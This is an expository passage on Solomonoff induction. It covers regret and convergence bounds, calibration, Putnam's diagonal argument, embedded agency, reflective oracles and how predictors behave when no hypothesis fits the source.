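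Even though none of Alice's programs predicts the orb's digits, a program can treat the digits as random and still use them to forecast theorems. If that strategy works, Alice's regret relative to it is bounded, so she cannot keep treating the orb's success as coincidence, and her forecasts of theorems have to become about as good as Bob's.

The guarantee is only relative, so M may do no better than chance if no computable method predicts the data well. Sterkenburg compares the idea to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, in which Reichenbach argued that induction cannot be shown to succeed but will succeed if any method does. Sterkenburg also warns against the stronger claim that M's forecasts converge to the correct bits on every sequence where some expert's forecasts do. That claim is false for mixtures in general, and only the regret bound is guaranteed.

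M also has to be incomputable to provide this guarantee. Alice is therefore a different kind of predictor from Bob, and no actual forecaster can replace her.

### What a rival knew in advance

A limit of −log *w* can still be very large. A good weather model may need millions of bits of code and stored measurements, and a search that starts with no knowledge could lose millions of bits before it predicts as well as the model. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) addresses this by letting every program read a string *q* of background information, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A program that needs the text of *Hamlet* can then contain a short instruction for finding it in *q* instead of the whole play.

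Let M^*q* be the universal mixture with access to *q*, and let *p* be the complete code of a rival predictor, including any data it stores and any random bits it uses. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, on any data *x*,

regret of M^*q* relative to the rival ≤ log₂(M^(*p*,*q*)(*x*) / M^*q*(*x*)) + a constant,

where M^(*p*,*q*) can read both strings and the constant depends only on the universal machine. The logarithm is the algorithmic mutual information between the rival's code and the data, given *q*. It measures how many bits of loss the search would save on *x* if it could also read the rival's code.

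The proof again uses dominance. A search that can read *p* can also run it, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The rival's advantage over M^*q* is therefore at most the amount by which reading *p* would reduce the search's loss, plus that constant.

For some rivals, this limit is far lower than the length of their code. Suppose a rival's code contains a simple rule and a million random bits unrelated to the data. Its length alone would allow a regret of about a million bits, but the new limit is small because almost none of those bits would help the search to predict. A rival that stores the results of 500 evenly matched games in advance has about 500 bits of information about the data, and M^*q* may lose 500 bits more than this rival.

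To examine whether someone could write a rival of the second kind on purpose, Ebtekar and colleagues consider a design process that uses *q*, some random bits and *r* bits of new instructions to write the rival's code. They prove that the code's expected information about the data is at most *r* bits plus a constant. Luck can add to this, but the chance of gaining *k* further bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a million for 20 bits. They conclude that no realistic predictor does substantially better than M^*q*.

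For this conclusion, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that an engineer is a computable process whose information is already in *q*. An engineer with private knowledge of the data could write a better predictor, so they recommend putting everything she knows into *q*. The conclusion therefore requires the designers of predictors to be computable, but it does not restrict the data.

They also consider rivals that run for a very long time to approximate M^*q* and then beat it. If such a rival stops after *t* steps, it can add to the regret only about as many bits as it takes to describe a suitable time limit. To gain *k* bits this way, it has to run for about as long as the longest-running *k*-bit program that eventually halts. This time grows faster than any computable function of *k*. A Turing machine with five states can run for 47,176,870 steps before halting, and some with six states run for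 far more steps than there are atoms in the universe before they halt.

The forecasts depend on whether past data enters the search as background information *q* or as the beginning of the sequence. As a run of 0s in the sequence grows, M's probability for a 1 approaches zero. If the search instead starts afresh with those 0s only in *q*, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive number however many 0s *q* contains, because the search scores programs only on the new data and "always 1" is a short program. Starting afresh limits the regret in each episode, but the limit on total regret is multiplied by the number of episodes. To minimize total loss, Ebtekar and colleagues recommend using one continuous sequence.

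A dual bound holds when a computable measure μ generates the data. The expected total loss of M^*q* exceeds that of every other predictor, computable or not, by at most the complexity of μ given *q*, plus a constant. No predictor has a lower expected log loss on data from μ than μ itself, so a bound on the regret relative to μ also bounds the regret relative to every other predictor.

Ebtekar and colleagues prefer their bound for arbitrary data. They argue that our knowledge restricts which predictors we can build but does not restrict nature, so the complexity of μ may be high. They add that it is often unclear which measure to call the source. The same bits could come from a loaded coin or from a source that gives them probability one.

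Those are good reasons for someone who only wants a low loss. But a comparison with computable rivals isn't enough to show whether a forecast of 80% is accurate, since all the rivals may be inaccurate too.

### Convergence when a program fits

Solomonoff's convergence theorem concerns the difference between M's forecasts and the true probabilities. Suppose that the data come from a computable measure μ with weight *w* in the mixture. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, state a version of the result in which the expected squared errors, summed over all steps, satisfy

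Σ E[(M's forecast − μ's forecast)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/*w*).

Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes μ. Since *w* equals 2^(−K(μ)) up to a constant factor that depends on the machine, the right-hand side is about (ln 2 / 2) K(μ), or 0.35 K(μ).

The proof starts from the regret bound. In natural logarithms, M's total regret relative to μ is at most ln(1/*w*) on every string, so its expected value is also at most ln(1/*w*). Now consider a single step on which the true probability of a 1 is *a* and the forecast is *b*. The expected regret on that step is

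*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)),

and a standard inequality due to Mark Pinsker shows that this is at least 2(*a* − *b*)². With a true probability of 80% and a forecast of 65%, for example, the expected regret is 0.054 and 2(*a* − *b*)² is 0.045. If M leaks some probability to programs that stop, its loss is only greater, so the inequality still holds. Adding up the steps and dividing by two gives the theorem.

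If K(μ) is 100 and we ignore the constant, the expected sum of the squared errors is at most about 35. An error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so we should expect such errors on at most about 3,500 steps, even if the sequence never ends. Over a million steps, that is 0.35% of the forecasts. Because the expected sum is finite, the errors approach zero with probability one.

An expected count of 3,500 still allows rare sequences with many more errors. By itself, it only shows that the chance of more than about 9,000 errors above 0.1 is below 40%. Hutter and Muchnik prove a sharper bound, which puts this chance below 1 in 20,000 for the normalized forecasts.

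The theorem puts no limit on when the errors happen. For example, a short program can describe a source that behaves like a fair coin for 10¹² steps and then prints only 0s. M will make some large errors just after the change, however well it has predicted up to then. In general, nobody can calculate a step after which all the errors will be small.

Convergence is also a weaker guarantee for very small probabilities. Hutter and Muchnik describe a source whose probability of a 1 on step *n* is 1/(2*n*³). With a probability of about 45%, this source produces only 0s. After *n* 0s, M's forecast of a 1 falls no faster than about 1/*n*², up to a constant factor. The difference between M's forecast and the true probability approaches zero, but the forecast is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to *n*. This matters little if we compare forecasts with frequencies to the nearest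 percentage point, but it could matter a great deal to an insurer. For the bits that actually occur, however, the ratio of M's forecast to the true probability approaches one.

### From convergence to calibration

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a forecaster is calibrated on data drawn from its own distribution. The data can come from any measure, as long as the forecasts are that measure's conditional probabilities. If a selection rule picks out infinitely many steps, the average forecast and the frequency of 1s on those steps approach each other with probability one.

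The reason is similar to the law of large numbers. Given the past, the expected difference between the outcome and the forecast is zero on every selected step, so the differences tend to cancel out. After *N* selected steps, the typical gap between the average forecast and the frequency is at most 1/(2√*N*), or half a percentage point when *N* is 10,000. The rule may use the forecasts themselves, and if it selects every step with a forecast between 79% and 81%, the result is calibration in the ordinary sense.

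Dawid's theorem alone is no reason to trust a forecaster. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of heads is calibrated on tosses of a fair coin, the source those forecasts describe, but badly miscalibrated on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Likewise, M is calibrated on data drawn from M, but we want to know whether it is calibrated on data from some other source.

We use the normalized version of M here, so that it is a measure. If a program fits the source μ, then by dominance, an event with probability δ under M has probability at most δ/*w* under μ. By Dawid's theorem, M gives probability zero to a failure of its own calibration. The bound is then also zero, so M is calibrated with probability one on data from μ, under any selection rule that we fix in advance.

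M's calibration also follows from convergence. By Dawid's theorem, μ's forecasts are calibrated on data from μ. Because M's forecasts approach μ's, the average difference between them on the selected steps tends to zero, so M's forecasts are calibrated on that data too.

With *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an event can be about 10³⁰ times likelier under μ than under M. But the chance under M of a large gap between the average forecast and the frequency shrinks exponentially with the number of selected forecasts. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of this kind, shows that after about 3,700 selected forecasts, the chance under μ of a gap of more than ten percentage points is below 1%. A rule that selects only a few steps provides no such assurance.

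All of these guarantees require a positive *w*. If the source's measure has no weight in the mixture, an event to which M assigns probability zero may be certain to happen, and we can infer nothing about the data we have from M's calibration on data drawn from M itself.

### Random sequences on which convergence fails

"With probability one" allows for exceptions whose total probability is zero. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, and M would then forecast heads with near certainty instead of 50%. That sequence plainly does not look like the product of a fair coin, but other exceptions may not be so easy to recognize.

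Per Martin-Löf made this idea precise in 1966. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a measure μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as the law of large numbers. Leonid Levin later gave an equivalent definition using M, in which a sequence is random for μ if M's total loss on it is never more than some fixed number of bits below μ's.

Hutter and Muchnik showed that for some universal machines, M's forecasts do not converge to 50% on at least one sequence that is random for a fair coin.

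We can construct a random sequence bit by bit from any universal mixture M. The next bit is 0 unless appending 0 would make M's probability for the whole string higher than the fair coin's, in which case the next bit is 1. M's probability therefore never exceeds the coin's along this sequence, so the sequence is random.

We then define a semimeasure ν that distributes the coin's probability only over sequences that come before ours in dictionary order. Wherever our sequence has a 0, every earlier sequence with the same past also has a 0, so ν forecasts a 0 with certainty. A mixture of 99% ν and 1% M is still universal, because it dominates everything that M dominates. On our sequence, the mixture infinitely often gives 0 a probability of at least 96%, although the true probability is always 50%.

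In *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extends the result from the fair coin to every computable measure whose forecasts always stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, which includes the loaded coin. Saarinen also reports a 2015 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that every universal mixture, not only a specially designed one, fails on some random sequence for the fair coin.

These results refute the claim that M succeeds on every sequence that passes all effective tests, and Saarinen considers them further evidence against the idea that Solomonoff induction is the gold standard for learning. But the exceptional sequences have total probability zero, and we need M itself to construct the one above, so we should not expect to get it by tossing a coin. The exceptions don't affect the calibration result, which also holds only with probability one.

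Hutter and Muchnik found that a mixture over only the computable measures converges on all random sequences. This is another reason to ask, as Sterkenburg does, why one should prefer M to that simpler mixture.

### The choice of machine

The constants in these theorems depend on the universal machine. If machine *U* needs a 1,000-bit interpreter to run the programs of machine *V*, a source with a 100-bit description on *V* may need 1,100 bits on *U*. The limit on the sum of squared errors then rises from about 35 to about 380, and the limit on the expected number of errors above 0.1 rises from about 3,500 to about 38,000. Both limits are finite, so M still converges, but the second is no longer useful to someone with only 10,000 observations.

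For log loss, the interpreter matters less in the long run. By dominance, the mixture for *U* loses at most 1,000 bits more than the mixture for *V* on any data. Their forecasts can still differ, and Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these universal predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree. But if a computable measure generates the data, both predictors converge on its probabilities, so with probability one they eventually agree.

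Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the problem by moving most of the choice of reference machine into the background information *q*. They fix one simple machine and put interpreters for all the languages we use into *q*. A program in any of these languages then needs only a few extra bits to point to the right interpreter, so they think the choice of reference machine matters little.

This is a good answer to the worry that an unsuitable machine will cause a large regret, but it does not single out one correct set of probabilities. Two people with different background information have different mixtures, and each has a guarantee only against rivals that contain little information beyond what that person already has. When data are few, their forecasts can differ widely.

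The table shows what follows from dominance in each case, with constants that depend on the machine left out.

| | A program computes the source's measure μ | No program fits the source |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss relative to a rival with weight *w* | At most −log₂ *w* bits higher, on every string | The same |
| Expected log loss relative to all predictors, computable or not | At most about K(μ) bits higher | No general limit |
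| Squared errors relative to the true probabilities | Expected sum of at most about 0.35 K(μ) | No general limit |
| Calibration under a selection rule fixed in advance | Holds with probability one if the rule selects infinitely many steps | Does not follow |
| Forecasts from two universal machines | Eventually agree, with probability one | May never agree, although their total losses stay within a constant of each other |

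## What it means that no program fits

For any finite record of data, some program stores the record and prints it. The full search therefore never runs out of programs that agree with the data so far, however strange the source is, so it is not obvious what it could mean for no program to fit.

No program fits a source when no single program, deterministic or random, computes the source's measure μ. This measure covers the whole sequence, including the bits that have not arrived yet. A program that fits a deterministic source can print the whole sequence, while one that fits a random source has to match the probabilities but not the outcomes.

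Legg, Poland and Zeugmann remark in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (2008) that Sherlock Holmes can find the culprit by eliminating suspects because the culprit is always one of them. Solomonoff induction eliminates programs that contradict the data, and some programs always remain, but the full sequence may be one that no program can print. Finite data cannot show whether this is so, because every finite string begins some sequences that a program can print and many more that no program can.

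### Programs that only print the past

Suppose the data so far are 1,000 bits with no pattern. One program stores them and continues with 0s, and another of about the same length stores them and continues with 1s, so the forecasts of such programs roughly cancel out. Solomonoff induction includes similar programs for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. Some of them would have matched the data whatever the source was, so the match is no evidence about the source.

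Programs that store the data also do little for the regret bound. A program that stores 1,000 bits has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it only limits M's loss on those data to about 1,000 bits, which is no better than forecasting 50% every time. After another 1,000 patternless bits, that program will almost certainly have made a mistake, and a program that stores all 2,000 bits only limits M's loss to about 2,000 bits. In contrast, a 100-bit program that fits the whole sequence would limit M's regret to 100 bits forever.

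For some sources, the programs that print the past grow very slowly. One example is the sequence whose bit *i* is 1 if program *i*, in a numbered list of all programs, eventually halts, and 0 if it does not. No program prints this whole sequence, because such a program would solve the halting problem. But if we know how many of the first *n* programs halt, we can find out which ones do by running all *n* in parallel until that many have halted, since the rest never will. A program that prints the first *n* bits therefore needs only *n*, the number of 1s among them and a fixed set of instructions.

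For a million bits, these two numbers take up about 50 bits, so M loses at most about 50 bits, plus a constant, over the first million steps of a sequence that no program fits. Without a fitting program, we lose the guarantees of convergence and calibration, but the forecasts can still be good.

### Which sources a program fits

| Source | Does a program print its exact output? | Does a program compute its measure? |
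|---|---|---|
| The binary digits of π | Yes | Yes |
| A fair coin | No, with probability one | Yes |
| A coin whose bias is an incomputable number | No, with probability one | No |
| The halting bits | No | No |
| A device that outputs whichever bit M thinks less likely | No | No |
| A device that does the same to a predictor we can run | Yes | Yes, but the predictor has not allowed for it |
| An encryption program with a random 256-bit key | Yes | Yes, but a search limited to 100-bit programs omits it |

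The fair coin shows why the definition is about measures. There are infinitely many programs, but we can list them all, while there are too many infinite sequences of tosses to list. The probability that some program prints all the tosses is therefore zero, even though a very short program computes the coin's measure.

By the same counting argument, almost every number between 0 and 1 is incomputable. If the bias of a bent coin could be any of these numbers, then strictly speaking no program fits the coin. This failure is harmless. After *k* 1s in *n* tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next 1 a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which approaches the true bias whatever it is. After a million tosses, the rule's expected loss is only about 9 bits higher than that of someone who knows the bias. M's regret relative to the rule is bounded, so M does almost as well.

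If we describe a source as emitting the digits of Chaitin's constant with certainty, no program fits it. But the digits pass every randomness test that a program can carry out, so no such test can show that a source of fair random digits is the wrong description.

A device that contradicts M's forecasts must compute them, which no program can do. If we can run the predictor, however, an ordinary program can contradict it, so the predictor fails on a computable source. The encryption program is also computable, but its key is usually too long for a search limited to programs of at most 100 bits, so such a search can't distinguish the encrypted output from coin tosses.

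### Putnam's theorem

Hilary Putnam published his diagonal argument in 1963 as an attack on Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg presents it as a conflict between two requirements for a universal predictor. The predictor's forecasts should converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, and the forecasts should themselves be computable. No predictor meets both.

To prove this, take any predictor *p* that a program can compute, and build a sequence against it one bit at a time:

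1. Calculate the probabilities that *p* gives to 0 and to 1 after the bits chosen so far.
2. Choose as the next bit one to which *p* gives a probability of at most 1/2. There always is one, because the two probabilities sum to one. In a tie, choose 0.
3. Add this bit to the sequence and repeat.

A program can carry out these steps by running *p*, so the sequence is computable. But *p* never assigns the next bit a probability above 50%, so its forecasts do not converge to the correct bits. Its log loss is at least one bit per step, while the program that prints the sequence has zero loss, so after *n* steps the regret of *p* relative to that program is at least *n* bits.

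A program that can calculate *p*'s forecasts only to a chosen precision may be unable to recognise an exact tie. It can instead calculate them to within one percentage point and choose as the next bit whichever appears less likely. Then *p* gives that bit a probability of at most 51%, which is enough for the proof.

The resulting sequence can be very simple. Against a forecaster who always says 50%, every step is a tie, which produces a 0, so the sequence is 0000…. Against Laplace's rule, the first step is also a tie and produces a 0. The rule then assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a 1, so the next bit is a 1, and the step after that is a tie again. The sequence is 010101…, and the rule never assigns the correct bit a probability above 50%.

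Legg and colleagues show that the sequence's shortest program is at most a constant longer than the predictor's, because a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each answer. To learn every sequence that has a program of up to *n* bits, a predictor must therefore be at least about *n* bits long, and slightly more than that is enough.

For every *n*, some predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*, but we cannot always identify one. For any fixed system of axioms, there is a limit on *n* beyond which we cannot prove that any particular predictor does this. Legg and colleagues estimate that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and machine.

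The argument also applies when computing time is limited, because reversing an answer takes almost no time. A search might run every program of up to *L* bits for at most *s* steps. A program that contradicts this search needs little more than the search's code and the values of *L* and *s*, so it may be short enough to meet the length limit. But it has to repeat the entire search before each bit, so it exceeds the time limit.

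### Why semimeasures do not escape the theorem

Computability theory seems to offer a way out. The proof that no program solves the halting problem used a function *g* that has a value for every number *n*. When program *n* halts on input *n*, *g*(*n*) is its output plus 1. If we instead leave *g*(*n*) undefined whenever program *n* runs forever on input *n*, some program can compute *g*. That program never finishes when run on its own number, so there is no contradiction.

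Levin's framework does the same with probabilities. No computable measure dominates all the other computable measures, because the forecasts of such a measure would satisfy both of Putnam's requirements, which is impossible. The larger class of lower-semicomputable semimeasures does contain a member, M, that dominates all the others.

Sterkenburg objects that the escape works for M as a semimeasure but not for M as a predictor. M's forecasts are only limit computable, so M falls outside the class of predictors that the escape was supposed to justify.

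Putnam's argument still applies, one level higher, if we accept all limit-computable predictors. A machine with a table of answers to the halting problem can find out when a series of estimates will never again move by more than a chosen amount, so it can calculate any limit-computable forecast to any precision. If it always prints the bit that appears less likely under a predictor's forecasts, it produces a limit-computable sequence on which that predictor fails. Giving the predictor a table too doesn't help, because a machine at the next level can produce a sequence on which it fails. Sterkenburg notes that the argument works at every level of the standard hierarchy.

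A supporter of Solomonoff induction could still claim that M is the best available compromise between Putnam's two requirements. Sterkenburg replies that one could as easily call it unsatisfactory on both counts, since it is not computable and covers more sources than we asked for. He argues that if a method must meet both requirements, we should conclude that no universal prediction method exists.

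### Approximations that never agree

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection that M depends on the choice of universal machine by saying that the mixtures for different machines almost surely agree in the long run. They also usually answer the objection that M is incomputable by saying that we can use computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they cannot rely on both replies, because the approximations need not agree with one another.

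For any computable measure, Putnam's construction builds an infinite sequence to which that measure gives probability zero, because the sequence's probability is a product of infinitely many factors of about 1/2 or less. A different computable measure may give the same sequence a positive probability.

Suppose one forecaster always assigns a 50% probability to the next bit being 0, while another gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a program that prints only 0s. If the data are all 0s, the second assigns more than 99.9% probability to another 0 after ten bits, while the first still assigns 50% after a million.

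Neth also uses a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart about two forecasters who see the same data. If one gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarization, in which the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event approaches 100 percentage points as the data accumulate.

If we accepted only approximations that rule out the same events, they would agree in the long run. But they would then all exclude the same computable sequences before any data arrive, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

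Another response is that one's real probabilities are M's and the approximation is only a tool for calculating them. Neth doubts that a person or a machine can hold a prior that no program can compute. Even if it is possible, other people receive only the approximate forecasts, so the calibration of those forecasts is what matters in practice.

The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who claims that Solomonoff induction provides a prior without substantive assumptions. It is less of a problem for subjective Bayesians, who already accept that every prior contains some.

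### A reasoner inside its world

Putnam's theorem involves an opponent trying to defeat the predictor, but Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a reason to expect misspecification even without one. A forecaster is part of the world, so a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a fully detailed model of the forecaster. That model alone would be as big as the forecaster, leaving no room for everything else. The true description of the world is therefore not among the hypotheses that the forecaster can hold.

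"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can keep every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand and is much smaller than it. Standard theory describes agents like Alexei. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that chooses actions using Solomonoff's mixture, learns about computable environments but is itself incomputable.

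Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains good reasoning only for an agent far larger than its world. They do not mind that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory can explain something without being a practical design.

This is not conclusive as an argument about storage. A short program can describe something enormous, and a program can even contain a description of its own code. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe are simple, a short program might describe the whole world, including the forecaster. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that a small agent might know the true physics but be able to work out its consequences only very roughly.

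The argument is much stronger when we consider time. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the next observation. A forecaster who ran the true program of the world to get this probability would have to simulate everything up to that observation, including her own simulation, before the observation happened. The full search can include the true program because it ignores running time, but a search that has to produce forecasts on schedule cannot use it.

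However, a forecaster does not always need a model of the whole world. For example, the measure of a fair coin is simple even though the physics of each toss is complicated. The problem is greater for data such as the weather or share prices, where good forecasts depend on a vast number of details. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without a true hypothesis, the weights of the hypotheses can oscillate forever and the probabilities may be miscalibrated.

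A predictor inside the world faces another difficulty, because its forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so the published map will be wrong however much the mapmaker knows.

### Players who predict each other

Games create this difficulty whenever each player benefits from outguessing the other. In rock-paper-scissors, two players cannot both predict each other better than chance and both use their predictions to win.

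In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies, and this prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if both priors contain a grain of truth and both players choose their best responses, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

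The difficulty is finding a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. The class consists of strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies does best by also using one, so the class contains a grain of truth.

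If we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer always contains a player's best strategy. A player who defects first may do best to switch to cooperating, to win back an opponent who plays tit for tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class defects first and cooperates later.

Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two players who both forecast with M have the same problem, because their classes contain every computable opponent but no program can imitate the opponent they face. Demski and Garrabrant point out that assuming realizability here can lead to a contradiction, whereas in other settings the assumption is often just doubtful.

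Simulation does not remove the circularity, because if A runs B's program to find out what B will do, and B's program runs A's, neither finishes. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) proposed a hypothetical device to solve this problem. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can consult it.

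Each question names a machine *T*, an input *x* and a number *p*, and asks whether *T* prints a 1 on *x* with probability greater than *p*. The oracle must obey two rules:

- If *T* prints a 1 with probability greater than *p*, the answer is yes.
- If *T* prints a 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*, the answer is no.

In all other cases, such as when the probability of a 1 is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

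A machine can query the oracle about whether the machine itself will print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the machine prints a 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is below 1/2, a 1 is more likely than a 0, so the first rule requires *q* to be 1. If *q* is above 1/2, a 0 is more likely, so the second rule requires *q* to be 0. Both cases are contradictions, so *q* must be 1/2. The machine then behaves like a fair coin, and a predictor that forecasts 50% is right.

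Leike and colleagues used the class of all strategies that machines with access to a reflective oracle can compute. It contains every computable strategy and best responses to a wide range of priors over the class, so a player who reasons about the entire class can still belong to it.

A grain of truth is not always enough for good play when the game is unknown. A Bayesian player may avoid an action because it believes the action could do permanent harm, and so never discover that it is safe. Leike and colleagues therefore proved that players who use Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria. Such a player picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights, and acts for a time as if it were true.

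Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players. They prove that such players, with beliefs over the same class, converge to approximate equilibria in known repeated games.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents another extension, in which agents predict their own actions as well as their environment. It uses a reflective oracle to define a hypothesis class that includes every computable universe and still contains a grain of truth.

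These solutions require unlimited computation. No program can compute a reflective oracle, although Leike and colleagues constructed one that is limit computable, as M's forecasts are. The players must also share an oracle, because different oracles may settle the undetermined cases differently. A machine with a table of answers to the halting problem could still calculate these players' forecasts and contradict them. The results prove that mutual prediction is not inherently contradictory, but they do not provide a predictor that we can run and whose class contains its opponents.

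### Whether nature is computable

Physics partly determines whether there are any sources that no program in the full search fits. The physical Church–Turing thesis is, roughly, the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical process can do. If it is true and the probabilities of random processes are also computable, M's hypothesis class includes every physical source.

The success of science gives this thesis some support, since physicists can calculate what their theories predict. But they could hardly have tested a theory whose predictions nobody could calculate, so we should expect successful theories to be computable even if nature is not.

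The opposite case often starts from counting. Wyeth and colleagues note that almost all strategies are incomputable, and the same is true of infinite sequences. This is weak evidence about nature, because the laws of nature need not be a random draw from all the mathematical possibilities. Observation cannot settle the question either, because some program fits any finite record. Sterkenburg seems right that the thesis is hard to evaluate.

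If a physical device could compute M's forecasts, it would do something that no Turing machine can, and the physical Church-Turing thesis would be false. Such a device could also be wired to output whichever bit M gives the lower probability, so in a world where M could be built, it could be applied to sources that no program fits.

In line with the view of programs as experts, Demski and Garrabrant reply that the method assumes its rivals are computable, not that the world is. This is a good defence of M's log loss, but not of everything we might want from M. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions still assume that the true environment is in the class, and Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without that assumption.

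## Calibration when the search space is too small

A predictor can keep its log loss close to that of its best hypothesis and still give bad answers to other questions. Besides oscillating weights and lost calibration, Demski and Garrabrant list three problems that may arise if no hypothesis fits the source: arbitrarily bad estimates of a mean, bad estimates of hidden variables, and mistakes about the causes of the data.

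Means are easy to get wrong when they depend on rare events. Suppose an event pays out a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, so the average payout is $1,000. A predictor has only two hypotheses, that the chance is one in a thousand or one in two. It soon settles on one in a thousand, and its log loss is about 0.0014 bits per step above the lowest possible. But its estimate of the average payout is $1 million, a thousand times too high. This factor would be larger if the event were rarer.

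A predictor can also be wrong about causes while its forecasts are good. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings storms. If no hypothesis in the class includes air pressure, the best available hypothesis may be that the barometer causes the storms. Its storm forecasts can be well calibrated, but it wrongly implies that we could prevent a storm by holding the needle still.

Calibration is less predictable. A class that leaves out the source of the data can ruin calibration or leave it unharmed, depending on the class. An example with a few coins illustrates this.

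### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

The essay *Radical Probabilism*, which defends the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory of rational belief, uses a fair coin to illustrate endless oscillation. The predictor has only two hypotheses, each with a starting weight of 1/2. One assigns heads a probability of 1/3 on every flip, and the other assigns it 2/3.

A head is twice as likely under "2/3" as under "1/3", so each head doubles the odds in favour of "2/3" and each tail halves them. In base-2 logarithms, the odds move by exactly one bit per flip. The log-odds therefore equal the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. If this lead is *D*, the weight of "2/3" is 2^*D* / (2^*D* + 1), and the forecast of heads is

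(2^(*D*+1) + 1) / (3 × (2^*D* + 1)).

| Heads minus tails | Weight of "2/3" | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 89% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 97% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66.6% |

When tails are ahead, "1/3" gets these weights instead and the forecasts fall towards 33.3% in the same way.

For a fair coin, the lead takes a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. At each return the two weights are equal, and the next flip moves them to 2/3 and 1/3, so they never converge.

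Between returns, the lead wanders further from zero. After 10,000 flips its typical size is 100, which means odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. At that point, there is about a 93% chance that one hypothesis has more than 99.9% of the weight. Returns also become rarer. On average there are about 79 in the first 10,000 flips, but only about 800 in the first million. The predictor therefore almost always gives nearly all the weight to one of two false hypotheses.

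This makes its forecasts badly calibrated. On average, more than 90% of the first 10,000 forecasts are within one percentage point of 1/3 or 2/3, and the share approaches 100% as the flips continue. But the chance of heads is 50% on every flip, so heads come up about half the time whether the forecast is near 1/3 or 2/3.

The two errors usually don't cancel out in the average over all flips, even though the coin favours neither side. By the arcsine law, a standard result about random walks, there is a 50% chance that one hypothesis has been ahead for more than 85% of a long series of flips, and more flips do not reduce this chance. When this happens, the average forecast is above 61% or below 39%.

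On a fair coin, a forecast of 1/3 or 2/3 has an expected loss of 1.085 bits, compared with exactly 1 bit for a forecast of 50%. Over 10,000 flips, each hypothesis therefore loses on average about 850 bits more than a constant forecast of 50%. The mixture loses about 810 bits more, slightly less than either hypothesis, because its forecasts are close to 50% when the counts of heads and tails are nearly equal. Its regret relative to either hypothesis never exceeds 1 bit, since each has a prior weight of 1/2, but this bound compares the mixture only with two bad forecasters.

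A fixed, equal average of the two hypotheses would forecast 50% on every flip and be perfectly calibrated. The mixture starts at this average but moves away from it after the first flip, because under Bayes' rule each flip is evidence about which hypothesis is true. *Radical Probabilism* objects that the thousandth swing in the odds counts for as much as the first. A sensible reasoner who had watched the odds rise and collapse many times would shift their forecasts less.

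In the essay's imaginary dialogue, a defender of Bayes' rule answers that his prior gives a fair coin probability zero, so he does not mind what his method would do in a world he is certain he does not live in. Jeffrey replies that the real world is never among the hypotheses, because it is too big to write down. The defender is right about his own prior. By Dawid's theorem, the mixture gives probability zero to its own miscalibration. But with a fair coin this miscalibration is certain, so the zero probability gives no assurance of calibration here.

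Bayes' rule does not check past forecasts against outcomes, but anyone who kept a record of both would notice the problem fairly soon. A calibrated forecaster who has given heads a 67% probability a hundred times expects 67 heads, and 50 is more than three standard deviations too few.

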